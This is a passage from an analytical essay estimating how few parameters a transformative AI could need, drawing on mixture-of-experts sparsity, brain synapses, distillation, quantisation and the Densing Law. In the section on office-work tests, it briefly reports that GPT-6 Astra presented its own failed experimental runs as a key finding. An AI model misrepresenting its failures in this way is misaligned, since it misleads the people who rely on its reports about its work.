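Reasoning may depend more on active size. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, models with the same loss did equally well on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, however sparse they were. But the sparser models did worse on a reading test that required finding an answer in a passage. The paper suggests this was because they did too little computation per token. It also found that writing out their reasoning helped sparse models more than it helped dense models of similar active size. The reading result doesn't contradict *MobileMoE*, which compared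 models of similar active size rather than equal loss.

There is also a theoretical argument for counting active parameters. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) proves upper limits on the error of certain sparse transformers. These limits fall as the active parameter count grows, at the same rate as for dense networks, and the extra experts mostly just raise them slightly because the model has to choose between experts. But the proof covers the worst case, so real models can do better if their experts specialise, as the storage experiments suggest they do.

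### The cost of running a sparse model

Matching sparse and dense models by running cost gives another set of equivalents, because arithmetic is not the only thing that can slow a model down. To generate a token, the computer must also read the parameters it needs from memory and, if the model is large, pass data between several chips.

For a single user, the number of active parameters usually determines how fast a model writes. coder543 compares a small desktop machine that can read 273 GB a second with a graphics card that can read 936 GB a second. At 4 bits per parameter, a sparse model with 3 billion active parameters could write at most 182 tokens a second on the desktop machine, while a dense model with 24 billion parameters could write at most 78 on the graphics card.

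A company serves many users at once, and their tokens need different experts. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives a formula for how many experts a computer must read when it processes *b* tokens together and each token uses one in *s* of the experts:

number of experts × (1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*)

Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, so *s* is 16. One token requires 8 experts, 16 tokens require about 82, and 64 tokens require about 126. With enough users, the computer reads nearly the whole model at every step, although it still uses only the active part to compute each token.

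Epoch AI compared the original GPT-4 with dense models, assuming it has 1.8 trillion total parameters and 275 billion active ones. When GPT-4 processes a prompt, or generates text slowly for many users, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so it costs about as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters. When it generates text quickly, the equivalent dense model has 1.8 trillion parameters measured by memory reads, 635 billion by data passed between chips, and 400 billion by number of layers. Epoch AI gave memory reads half the weight and the other two measures a quarter each, and arrived at about 950 billion.

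Its rule of thumb is that a model using an eighth of its experts costs about as much to run as a dense model half its total size, and one using a quarter of them costs as much as a dense model 65% of its size. This holds for fast replies to short prompts. With very long prompts, the cost depends mostly on the design of the attention layers.

Applying all these measurements to Kimi K2 shows how much its dense-equivalent size depends on what the dense model has to match:

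| What the dense model has to match | Dense-equivalent size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per token | 32 billion | Active parameters |
| General capability | 179 billion | Geometric-mean rule |
| Training loss | About 190 billion | *Parameters vs FLOPs* |
| Training loss | 220 billion or more | Tian and colleagues |
| Cost of fast replies | Less than 500 billion | Epoch AI |
| Stored facts | About 770 billion | Allen-Zhu and Li |
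| Memory | 1 trillion | Total parameters |

Only the first and last rows are exact. The figures for loss and facts are extrapolated from models at least 30 times smaller, and most of the networks in the fact experiments were thousands of times smaller.

### Sparse firing in the brain

Most of a brain's neurons are also idle at any moment, but the share that fires depends on the length of the interval. At Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes a second, an average neuron in the cortex fires about once every six seconds. About 0.16% of neurons would fire in a hundredth of a second, 1.6% in a tenth of a second (about as fast as people can react) and 15% in a second. At one spike a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, about 10% would fire in a tenth of a second.

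By informal estimates, 0.5% to 2.5% of synapses are active at once, which corresponds to a period of 30 to 160 milliseconds at Lennie's firing rate. Kimi K2's active share of 3.2% is close to that range, but probably by coincidence, because the brain's share depends on the length of the period chosen, and developers choose a model's share to suit their budgets and hardware. Some models on Raschka's list use a fifth of their parameters, and dense models use all of them.

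Sparsity in the brain is also much finer-grained. A mixture-of-experts model skips whole experts but uses every parameter in the ones it activates, whereas each neuron in the brain fires or stays silent separately.

Cannell argues that a silent neuron computes nothing of significance, so the brain's work should be measured by the signals its synapses handle. He puts the average firing rate at about 0.25 spikes a second, which across 100 trillion synapses makes 25 trillion signals a second. A program that multiplied every synapse's strength by its input each millisecond would do 100 quadrillion multiplications a second. That is 4,000 times the number of signals, and nearly all of the multiplications would be by zero.

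Graphics cards work best on large, full grids of numbers, so they can't easily skip scattered zeros. Cannell points out that such dense hardware has to store and multiply the zeros too. Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid this problem, because skipping a whole expert leaves the remaining grids full.

### Sparse wiring

The brain is sparse in its wiring as well as its firing, since most pairs of neurons have no connection. A grid with one entry for every possible connection among the cortex's 16 billion neurons would have 2.6×10²⁰ entries. Even if each neuron had 10,000 synapses, only one entry in 1.6 million would represent an actual connection.

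Neurons connect mostly to others nearby, so storing the cortex as many small grids would waste less space than storing it as one full grid. Suppose a group of 100,000 neurons each received 10,000 inputs from within the group. A full grid for that group would have only ten entries per synapse, including zeros. Depending on how neatly the wiring divides into groups, storing the whole cortex could therefore take ten entries per synapse or a million.

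A program can avoid storing the zeros by listing only the real connections, but then it has to record where each one leads. Identifying one neuron among 100,000 takes 17 bits, and identifying one among 16 billion takes 34. Both are far more than the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse's strength. A parameter in a dense grid doesn't need an address, because its position already identifies the neurons it connects.

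This makes a synapse harder to compare with a parameter. If the brain's wiring is precise and carries useful information, a synapse could be worth several parameters. If many other wiring patterns would work equally well, then which neurons a synapse connects carries little useful information. Some simulations of brain-like networks suggest that sparse wiring may also help a large network learn from little data, in which case the wiring would aid learning more than it would store knowledge.

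Mixture-of-experts models don't share the brain's sparse wiring, because each expert has a parameter for every possible connection between its parts. Their sparsity is much more like that of the brain's firing.

### Which size to set against synapses

For questions about storage, the right comparison is between total parameters and all synapses. Like an inactive synapse, a parameter in an idle expert takes up space and can hold information. By this measure, Kimi K2 is about a hundredth the size of a brain with 100 trillion synapses. The upper bound the brain sets on the smallest possible size is also a bound on total parameters.

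Comparisons of computation should match active parameters with the signals that synapses handle. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, which makes 128 billion uses a second at a reading speed of four tokens a second. Cannell's estimate of synaptic signals per second in the brain is about 200 times higher. The gap is smaller if one second of thought is equivalent to more than four tokens.

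Comparing a model's active parameters with all of a brain's synapses mixes the two questions. It makes Kimi K2 seem 3,000 times smaller than a brain, but only because it includes the brain's idle synapses and leaves out the model's idle parameters.

The same problem affects the comparison with GPT-3 that opened the discussion of synapses. GPT-3 is dense, so it uses all its parameters on every token, while most of the brain's synapses are idle at any moment. If the geometric-mean rule applied to the brain, with 1.6% of its synapses active, the brain would be equivalent to a dense model with about 13 trillion parameters, or 72 times the size of GPT-3 instead of 570 times. Nobody has tested the rule on anything like a brain, so this figure is only an illustration. But it suggests that a dense network could match a brain with considerably fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, even if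 each synapse does as much as a parameter when it is in use.

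## Distillation and other ways of shrinking a trained model

A sparse model doesn't use most of its parameters for any one token, but a computer still has to store them all. To make a model that takes up little space, developers often train a large one and then shrink it. They can train a smaller network to imitate it (distillation), delete some of its parameters (pruning) or store each parameter in fewer bits (quantisation). The shrunken model's performance shows how many of the original parameters a skill needs once it has been learned.

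### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a language model learns only which token came next in a text. If the text reads "She poured the coffee into a mug", the right answer is "mug" and everything else is equally wrong. A teacher model gives a probability for every token it knows, perhaps 50% for "mug", 40% for "cup" and almost nothing for "Tuesday". The student learns to match all of these numbers, so a single example also teaches it that "cup" would have been nearly as good. Its loss at each position is

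−Σ *p*(*v*) ln *q*(*v*)

where *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *v*, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Ordinary training uses the same formula, with *p* equal to 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others.

Companies that sell access to closed models often keep these probabilities private, so many student models learn only from text that a teacher model wrote. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) explains that this creates a mismatch, because the student is trained to continue the teacher's text but in use has to continue its own, including its mistakes.

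On-policy distillation removes the mismatch by training the student on its own answers. As *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes it, the student writes an answer, and the teacher then calculates the probability it would have given each token. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the difference between the log probabilities is ln 10, or about 2.3, and training makes that token less likely. Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 were all trained with this method.

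### When distillation beats ordinary training

The largest controlled study of distillation is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They used teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. In some experiments they kept the teacher fixed and varied the student's size and data, and in others they did the reverse. A teacher's size and training data turned out to affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. Their law is

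*L*ₛ = *L*ₜ + *g* × (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^γ

*L*ₛ and *L*ₜ are the losses of the student and the teacher, and *N* and *D* are the student's parameter count and number of training tokens. The bracket contains the same kind of size and data penalties as the Chinchilla law. The factor *g* measures how hard the teacher is to imitate. It grows as the teacher improves, following one power law while the teacher is a weaker learner than the student and another once it is stronger. The law fits the measured losses to within about 1%.

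Distillation works better than ordinary training when the student model has limited data or computation. With enough of either, ordinary training catches up, though larger students need more before it does. With unlimited data, a student of a given size can reach the same best loss either way. Distillation therefore doesn't lower the minimum model size set by the loss law, but it lets a small model get close to that minimum with less data, so developers with limited data and computing budgets can train smaller models to the same loss.

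The teacher can account for nearly all of the total cost. Take a student with 1 billion parameters that trains on 1 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 100 billion parameters that trained on 2 trillion:

| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1.2×10²⁴ |
| Running the teacher to get its probabilities | 2×10²³ |
| Training the student | 6×10²¹ |

The student's own training is less than half a percent of the total. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the computation used to train the teacher, ordinary training always produced a better model than distillation for the same total computation. Distillation saves computation only if the teacher already exists, or if the developer will also use the teacher for something else, such as serving customers or training more students.

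A small transformative model could therefore take little compute to train and still depend on an earlier model that took a lot. But only the teacher's loss matters, so a smaller teacher trained on more data can replace a larger one. When the compute budget has to cover both training and running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

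Improving the teacher helps the student up to a point, then makes it worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In the law above, a better teacher lowers *L*ₜ but raises *g*, and eventually the second effect is larger. Busbridge and colleagues conclude that the gap is in learning capacity, which depends on training as well as size. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that giving the student more training changes which teacher suits it best.

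The gap also appears in on-policy distillation. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters and tested them on school and competition mathematics. The smallest student's score fell from 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher to 39.0% with a 7-billion one and 37.7% with a 14-billion one. The 14-billion-parameter student kept improving with larger teachers, from 77.7% to 87.3%. Every student that was larger than its teacher ended up scoring higher than the teacher, so even a weak teacher could help a stronger student.

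*SOD* (2026) found a similar gap in small models that use tools. A 0.6-billion-parameter student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 4-billion-parameter one. After the weight given to each step of the teacher's feedback was adjusted, the student did better with the larger teacher. So at least part of the gap comes from the training method, not from a limit on what the small network can learn.

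It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) compared teachers with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters on 11 reasoning tasks where distillation helped. They found signs of a capacity gap on eight of these tasks, but on only two of ten when the teachers differed in how long they reasoned instead of in size. When one teacher was much better at a task than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more examples to learn from. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets.

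A better teacher also can't fully make up for a student's small size. In experiments by Bao and colleagues that held the teacher fixed, a student's remaining errors were inversely proportional to roughly the 0.3 power of its size, so halving them would take about ten times as many parameters.

### Why training needs spare capacity

Distillation often works better than training a small network directly. Byrnes's explanation is that a learner needs room for many hypotheses that it will later discard. In the 2024 corrections to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he compares that room to a scratchpad that takes up most of the network. The rest is the model of the world that the network acts on, which occasionally changes when enough evidence accumulates for a guess on the scratchpad.

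If this is right, a network that starts large and loses parameters during training should do better than its final size suggests. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Journey Matters*. They pruned 20% to 80% of the parameters in the main layers of language models during training, and compared these models with ones of constant size. Two models trained on the same data reached about the same loss if they had the same average number of parameters over the whole run. Pruning worked best when it started after a quarter of the training computation and ended after three quarters.

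On that schedule, a network that starts with 1 billion parameters and finishes with 200 million averages about 400 million, so it should match an ordinary model twice its final size that was trained with the same computation. This is good evidence that spare capacity is most useful early in training, but a twofold saving is far smaller than one might expect from the scratchpad idea.

The result also fits the simpler explanation that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds good solutions more easily when it has more parameters to adjust. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) treats it as an open question whether this is the main purpose of the extra parameters, and whether another method could train small networks from scratch. Such a method would lower the smallest trainable size without needing a teacher model.

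### Lottery tickets

Byrnes connects his idea to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). It holds that a large network with random starting values contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task alone. They called this smaller network a winning ticket. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) describes how to find one:

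1. Start a large network with random parameter values and train it.
2. Delete the parameters that end up closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining parameters to their original starting values.
4. Train this smaller network on the same data.

Repeating the cycle gives smaller and smaller tickets. In the original experiments on small networks, winning tickets matched the full network's accuracy after a similar amount of training, and some learned faster and reached higher accuracy. For larger networks, including transformers, researchers had to reset the parameters to their values from shortly after training began instead of their initial random values, so these tickets benefit from a little of the full network's training.

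A winning ticket shows that a network can be trained at a size where most random starting points would fail, as with the 75-parameter adders. But nobody can recognise a ticket before training the full network, and Jin and colleagues note that repeating this search for a modern language model would be prohibitively expensive.

Later work suggests that tickets in trained language models are common. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a finished model works well even if it adjusts only a random subset of the parameters, provided the subset is large enough. The other parameters stay in the model, however, so the model does not get smaller.

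Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved a much stronger theoretical result in *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*. The width needed for an equivalent network grows only as a power of the logarithm of the original network's width, and the smaller network would learn in the same way. The proof applies to networks as they become extremely wide, so we can't use it to work out how far a particular model could shrink.

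### Why fewer bits make parameter count a poor unit

Most models store each parameter in 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different values. Quantising to 4 bits leaves 16 values, and quantising to 1 bit leaves two. Developers can round the parameters of a finished model, or simulate the rounding during training so that the network learns parameters that still work when rounded.

Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, used the second method on models with 0.8 billion to 3.9 billion parameters. They added precision to the Chinchilla law by replacing *N* with an effective number of parameters:

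effective parameters = *N* × (1 − *e*^(−*b*/3.32))

Here *b* is the average number of bits per parameter, including a small overhead for scale factors that groups of parameters share. The table applies the formula to the 24 GB graphics card in Byrnes's gaming PC and assumes that the parameters fill all 24 GB, leaving no room for working memory.

| Bits per parameter | Parameters that fit | Worth of each, compared with full precision | Effective parameters |
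|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 billion | 99% | 12 billion |
| 8.25 | 23 billion | 92% | 21 billion |
| 4.25 | 45 billion | 72% | 33 billion |
| 2.25 | 85 billion | 49% | 42 billion |
| 1.25 | 154 billion | 31% | 48 billion |

The same card can therefore hold a 12-billion-parameter model or a 154-billion-parameter one. The second has 13 times as many parameters but should perform like a model only four times the size of the first. For fixed memory, the formula always predicts better performance from more parameters with fewer bits each. Maskey and colleagues tested this by training models with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits, 12 billion at 4 bits and 31 billion at 1 bit, which need similar amounts of memory. The 1-bit model did best on tasks that required writing out an answer.

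The formula comes from small models and measures loss, so it may overestimate how well a model stores facts. Ternary networks stored facts poorly in Paudel and Sheshappanavar's tests.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information it takes to describe a trained network. A student network generates batches of text from a known sequence of random numbers, and a teacher picks which batch the student should train on. A file records only the picks, and anyone who has it can repeat the student's training exactly and get the same network. The file stays short as long as the student and the teacher nearly agree.

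Larger networks could be stored in shorter files than smaller networks with the same loss, even when they had about a hundred times as many parameters. Some needed less than 1 bit per parameter. A network with more parameters can therefore contain less information.

But short files don't show that a small network could do the same job. Rebuilding a network from its file takes nearly as much computation as training it, and produces the full-size network. Making the file can also be prohibitively slow, so for now the method is useful for measuring networks rather than distributing them. Qiu and colleagues also think part of the larger networks' advantage comes from the extra computation used to compress them.

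### How far precision can fall

Rounding a finished model to 4 bits usually does little damage, but rounding to 3 bits can do serious damage. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tried several rounding methods on models trained to reason at length. The ranges below show the lowest and highest figures across these methods.

| Model | Bits | Average score, reasoning tests | Average score, general tests | Extra reasoning tokens |
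|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 72.5 | 63.7 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 61.2–73.2 | 60.7–65.3 | 5–43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 45.7–67.1 | 60.3–62.7 | 25–292% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 74.8 | 73.0 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 | 74.1–77.3 | 71.7–73.3 | 4–43% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 64.4–74.7 | 68.7–71.3 | 19–60% |

Differences of a point or two mean little, because most of the tests had only 100 questions. The larger differences show that low precision hurts long reasoning more than short answers, and hurts the smaller model more than the larger one. A small model may have less redundancy to lose. If so, a developer can't simply multiply the savings from distillation by the savings from quantisation.

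Rounding also makes models reason at greater length, often repeating themselves. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B can produce each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit version, but it took slightly longer on one set of reasoning problems (292 seconds, compared with 285).

At 2 bits, small errors add up over a long chain of reasoning until the answer is wrong. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) traced the failures to particular stages and recovered much of the lost accuracy by fixing them. Judging by the 1-bit model, rounding during training probably allows lower precision than rounding afterwards.

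In theory, the limit is about 1.58 bits per parameter, enough for three values. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that networks with more than 1 bit per parameter can approximate any continuous function if they are big enough, while 1-bit networks can't. A language model doesn't need to approximate every function, so this doesn't rule out useful 1-bit models.

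The best precision also depends on the budget. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that more training computation favours fewer bits per parameter when memory is fixed. But *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) found that larger budgets favour higher precision for the arithmetic done during training. A well-funded developer might therefore train at fairly high precision and still store the finished model in very few bits.

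### What a smaller model loses

Shrinking a model tends to preserve the skills that developers train and test for better than its other skills. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, found that widely used pruning and distillation methods usually produced models with a lower capability density than the originals. A model's capability density is the size of the reference model that performs equally well, divided by the model's own size. If an 8-billion-parameter model performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model, its density is 1.5. A 4-billion-parameter version of it might perform like a 5-billion-parameter reference model, for a density of 1.25. That version would be less capable for its size than the original but still better than a 4-billion-parameter reference model. The finding is therefore compatible with distillation beating ordinary training at a fixed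 size.

Distillation can also weaken skills a student model already has. Kajitsuka and colleagues tested students with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks before and after training on a teacher's written reasoning, and most did worse afterwards. The students had already been trained thoroughly in mathematics, and learning to write like the teacher may have overwritten some of that training.

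In a chemistry example, *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter one. One of the smaller model's three chemistry scores rose by 6.5 points, but its scores fell by 3.9 points on other chemistry questions and by 5.0 points on questions outside chemistry.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning was then trained to imitate an earlier version of itself. The student lost all of its gains. Its score fell to about the same level when the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student had. The student was copying the teachers'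 way of reasoning, whether or not that led to more correct answers. Bao and colleagues similarly found that late in training, some students kept getting closer to their teachers while the students' accuracy fell.

Long tasks are a particular worry because Li and colleagues found that the teacher's feedback became less reliable the further a student got into a long answer. Training became unstable first at the late tokens, then at earlier ones. The researchers doubt that current on-policy methods will work for long reasoning or for tasks that take an agent many steps, which is the work a remote worker would most need to do.

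A student can store fewer facts than its teacher, so it will probably also lose the ones that its training text seldom mentions. That loss is acceptable for a cognitive core that can look those facts up.

### Synaptic pruning in children

The brain also removes connections as it learns. The density of synapses in a child's cortex rises quickly after birth, peaks in early childhood and then falls until around the end of adolescence. In parts of the frontal cortex, adult density is about two thirds of the peak. Frequently used synapses tend to survive.

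The brain's removal of synapses looks much like the pruning that Jin and colleagues did during training, and it fits Byrnes's idea that a learner needs room for guesses it will later drop. But the brain may remove synapses for other reasons, such as saving energy. The reduction is also small compared with distillation, where a student may have a tenth or a hundredth of its teacher's parameters. Distillation itself has no counterpart in the brain, because an adult brain doesn't train a smaller one to replace it.

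Adults also keep learning after pruning slows. Scientists gain most of their expertise in their twenties and later, and Byrnes thinks the adult cortex is still mostly scratchpad. The figure of 100 trillion synapses therefore describes a brain that is still learning, and childhood pruning doesn't show how much smaller a finished copy of its skills could be.

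## What released models show about size and capability

The most direct evidence would be a transformative model of known size, which would prove an upper bound on the smallest parameter count needed. The strongest systems of late 2026 come close to meeting some definitions of transformative AI but fall well short of others, and their developers keep the sizes secret. Smaller open models show more clearly how few parameters are needed to reach a given test score, and how quickly that number has fallen.

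### What the strongest systems can do

An OpenAI system has proved a famous open problem about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces between subatomic particles. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that the written proof is 1,147 pages long and that physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed its computer-checked version. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for one of its 2026 models, lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

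The same generation of models does much worse at office work. Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades them as it would grade an employee. Six models attempted 11 of these tasks in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, while Epoch would hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

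The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that called for judgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having seen many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer versions of both models along with four others and found that none met the employee standard.

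Results on freelance work are similar. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an AI's work on real projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark was first released.

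### How large these systems are

Developers of open models publish parameter counts. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total. For closed models there are only estimates. Bojie Li used models' knowledge of obscure facts to estimate that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 have a few trillion parameters each.

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, uses famous texts instead. Nearly every language model has trained on *Alice in Wonderland* many times over, so differences in how well models recite it should depend mainly on their size. Nikolić gives a model fragments of such texts, of varying lengths, and records how often it predicts the next word correctly. A statistical method then reduces hundreds of these accuracy figures to the single number *z* that best separates the models from one another, and a fitted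 curve converts it into a size:

ln(parameters) = *B* × *z* + *c*

On 19 dense open models, this method explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size. The method assumes that size is the main reason the models differ. If they differed more in training time than in size, *z* would measure training time.

Nikolić designed the method to give conservative lower bounds on a model's size, and the bounds held for all 16 sparse open models in the test. But lower bounds can't show that a small model is enough, which would require an upper bound on the size of a working model.

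The delay before a model's first token can give a rough estimate of its parameter count, because larger models take longer to process a prompt. One technique combines this delay with the model's width, estimated from the probabilities the model gives to a fixed set of tokens. On open models with more than 3 billion parameters, it estimated the parameter count to within 53%.

A looped model, which runs some of its layers twice, takes as long as a bigger one, so timing would overestimate its parameter count. Nikolić's method should be less affected, because looping would not let the model store more text. The newsletter Latent Space describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped".

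Training budgets and serving costs suggest a size for the largest models. Suppose that a developer trained a 2026 model with 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP, that the model uses an eighth of its parameters per token, and that the best ratio for such a model is 120 training tokens per active parameter. Putting *D* = 120*N* into the 6*ND* formula gives 720*N*² = 1.3×10²⁷, so *N* is about 1.3 trillion active parameters, or about 10 trillion in total.

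Hardware also roughly limits the size of models. One rack of the Nvidia chips that companies installed in 2025 has 14 terabytes of memory. If half of that holds parameters at 4 bits each, two racks can hold 28 trillion. Using more racks in sequence would slow the model down, because every token has to pass through each rack. A company therefore can't go far beyond 28 trillion parameters if it wants to serve customers at up to 80 tokens a second on these racks. These figures depend on guesses about budgets and server design, but they make it unlikely that any model on sale in 2026 has as many parameters as the brain has synapses, about 100 trillion.

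### What this proves under each definition

If a released model met the bar for transformative AI, the upper bound on the smallest possible size would fall from the brain's 100 trillion parameters to perhaps 10 to 30 trillion. Whether any released model meets that bar depends on how transformative AI is defined.

| Standard | Do the strongest systems meet it? | Upper bound from released models |
|---|---|---|
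| Karnofsky and Cotra: an economic transition like the industrial revolution | Not so far | None yet |
| Cotra's virtual human, who can do any remote job | No | None |
| Byrnes: science and technology at von Neumann's level | Partly, in mathematics | 10 to 30 trillion, if mathematics is enough |
| Mollick: as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost" | 10 to 30 trillion, if "almost" is enough |

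We can apply the economic definition only in hindsight. A model that exists today might be able to transform the economy once companies have reorganised around it, but we would learn only years later that it was large enough.

Both Epoch's tasks and the freelance projects show that current models fall short of Cotra's virtual human. Whether they meet Byrnes's bar is harder to judge. Solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades is the kind of thing von Neumann might have done, but he also opened up new fields and helped to design computers. In Epoch's tests, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. The Yang–Mills proof is also hard to use as a bound, because OpenAI may have used a larger model than it sells, and a model with no customers waiting doesn't have to be fast enough to fit the serving limit.

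In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI by the last standard in the table and judges that Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets it. Mollick points out that this definition leaves out most jobs, because using a computer is only part of them. It is therefore a weaker standard than Cotra's.

The failures don't prove a lower bound. If a model with 10 trillion parameters can't design a good chart, better training might fix the problem without adding parameters. Epoch has already dropped one basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Size also predicts the freelance results poorly. Fable 5 completed more than twice as many projects as GPT-5.5, which is the larger model by Li's central estimates. But Li's ranges overlap so much that Fable 5 could be the larger one.

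### How the Densing Law measures progress

Since nobody has built a transformative model of known size, another approach is to ask how fast the size needed for a fixed level of ability is falling. The best-known answer is the Densing Law, which Xiao and colleagues proposed in 2024. It tracks capability density, which they calculate in four steps:

1. They train six small reference models, with 5 million to 828 million parameters, on different amounts of the same text. From these runs they fit a law for how the loss on the answers to test questions falls with size and data.
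2. Models this small mostly score no better than guessing, so the team takes larger open models, measures both their loss and their test scores, and fits an S-shaped curve that converts one into the other.
3. Working backwards from any model's score, they find the loss that goes with it, and then the size at which a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would reach that loss. This is the model's effective size.
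4. They divide the effective size by the model's real parameter count.

They did this for 29 open models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density that any model had reached by a given date followed the line

ln(density) = *A* × *t* + *B*

with *t* in days and *A* about 0.007. Density therefore doubled every ln 2/0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched Mistral-7B four months after it came out, with about a third of the parameters.

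The version of the Densing Law study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models released from February 2023 to April 2025. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports that density, or capability per parameter, doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, density would have risen about 170-fold over those 26 months. The trend line follows the models with the highest density at each point in time, so a typical new model falls below it.

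### The frontier on one gaming PC

Epoch AI measured the same progress on fixed hardware. In August 2025, it found that a single top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The open models it compared had at most about 33 billion parameters. One of them, EXAONE 4.0 32B, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, the test of hard science questions, and 82% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% and 84% about seven months earlier.

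Newer data suggest that the lag was still about as long in early 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives a score of 144.9 to Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Alibaba released in February 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 142.0 twelve months earlier, and o3 had reached 147.3 ten months earlier, so the frontier passed Qwen's level between those two releases. Qwen 3.5 Flash is a sparse model with 35 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. At 4 bits per parameter, it takes up 17.5 GB, which would fit on the 24 GB card in Byrnes's 2023 gaming PC.

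That comparison is loose, because the uncertainty range for Qwen's score runs from 141 to 151. But it is fairly firm evidence that a network needs no more than about 35 billion parameters to match o1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these benchmarks, which is a modest standard.

The best open models of any size are closer to the frontier. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months.

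### Where the trend would lead

The Densing Law can't continue for long. The largest open model in Li's tests has 1.6 trillion parameters. If the size needed to match its scores halved every 3.5 months, a model with 1.3 billion parameters would be enough after three years, and one with 11 million would be enough after five. At 2 bits per parameter, the 11-million-parameter model could store 22 million bits. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of the English language alone takes up more than half that much. After ten years, 76 parameters would be enough, which is only slightly more than Zarechnev needed for a model that adds two numbers.

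The trend has to end sooner if the model must store more information. The table shows how long the trend would take to go from 1.6 trillion parameters down to some of the sizes that other kinds of evidence suggest.

| Possible minimum | Parameters | Time at one halving every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's corrected ceiling of 100 GB for a brain, at 2 bits each | 400 billion | 7 months |
| Byrnes's original 10 GB, at 2 bits each | 40 billion | 19 months |
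| Karpathy's cognitive core | 1 billion | 37 months |
| An outline of a million topics | 150 million | 47 months |

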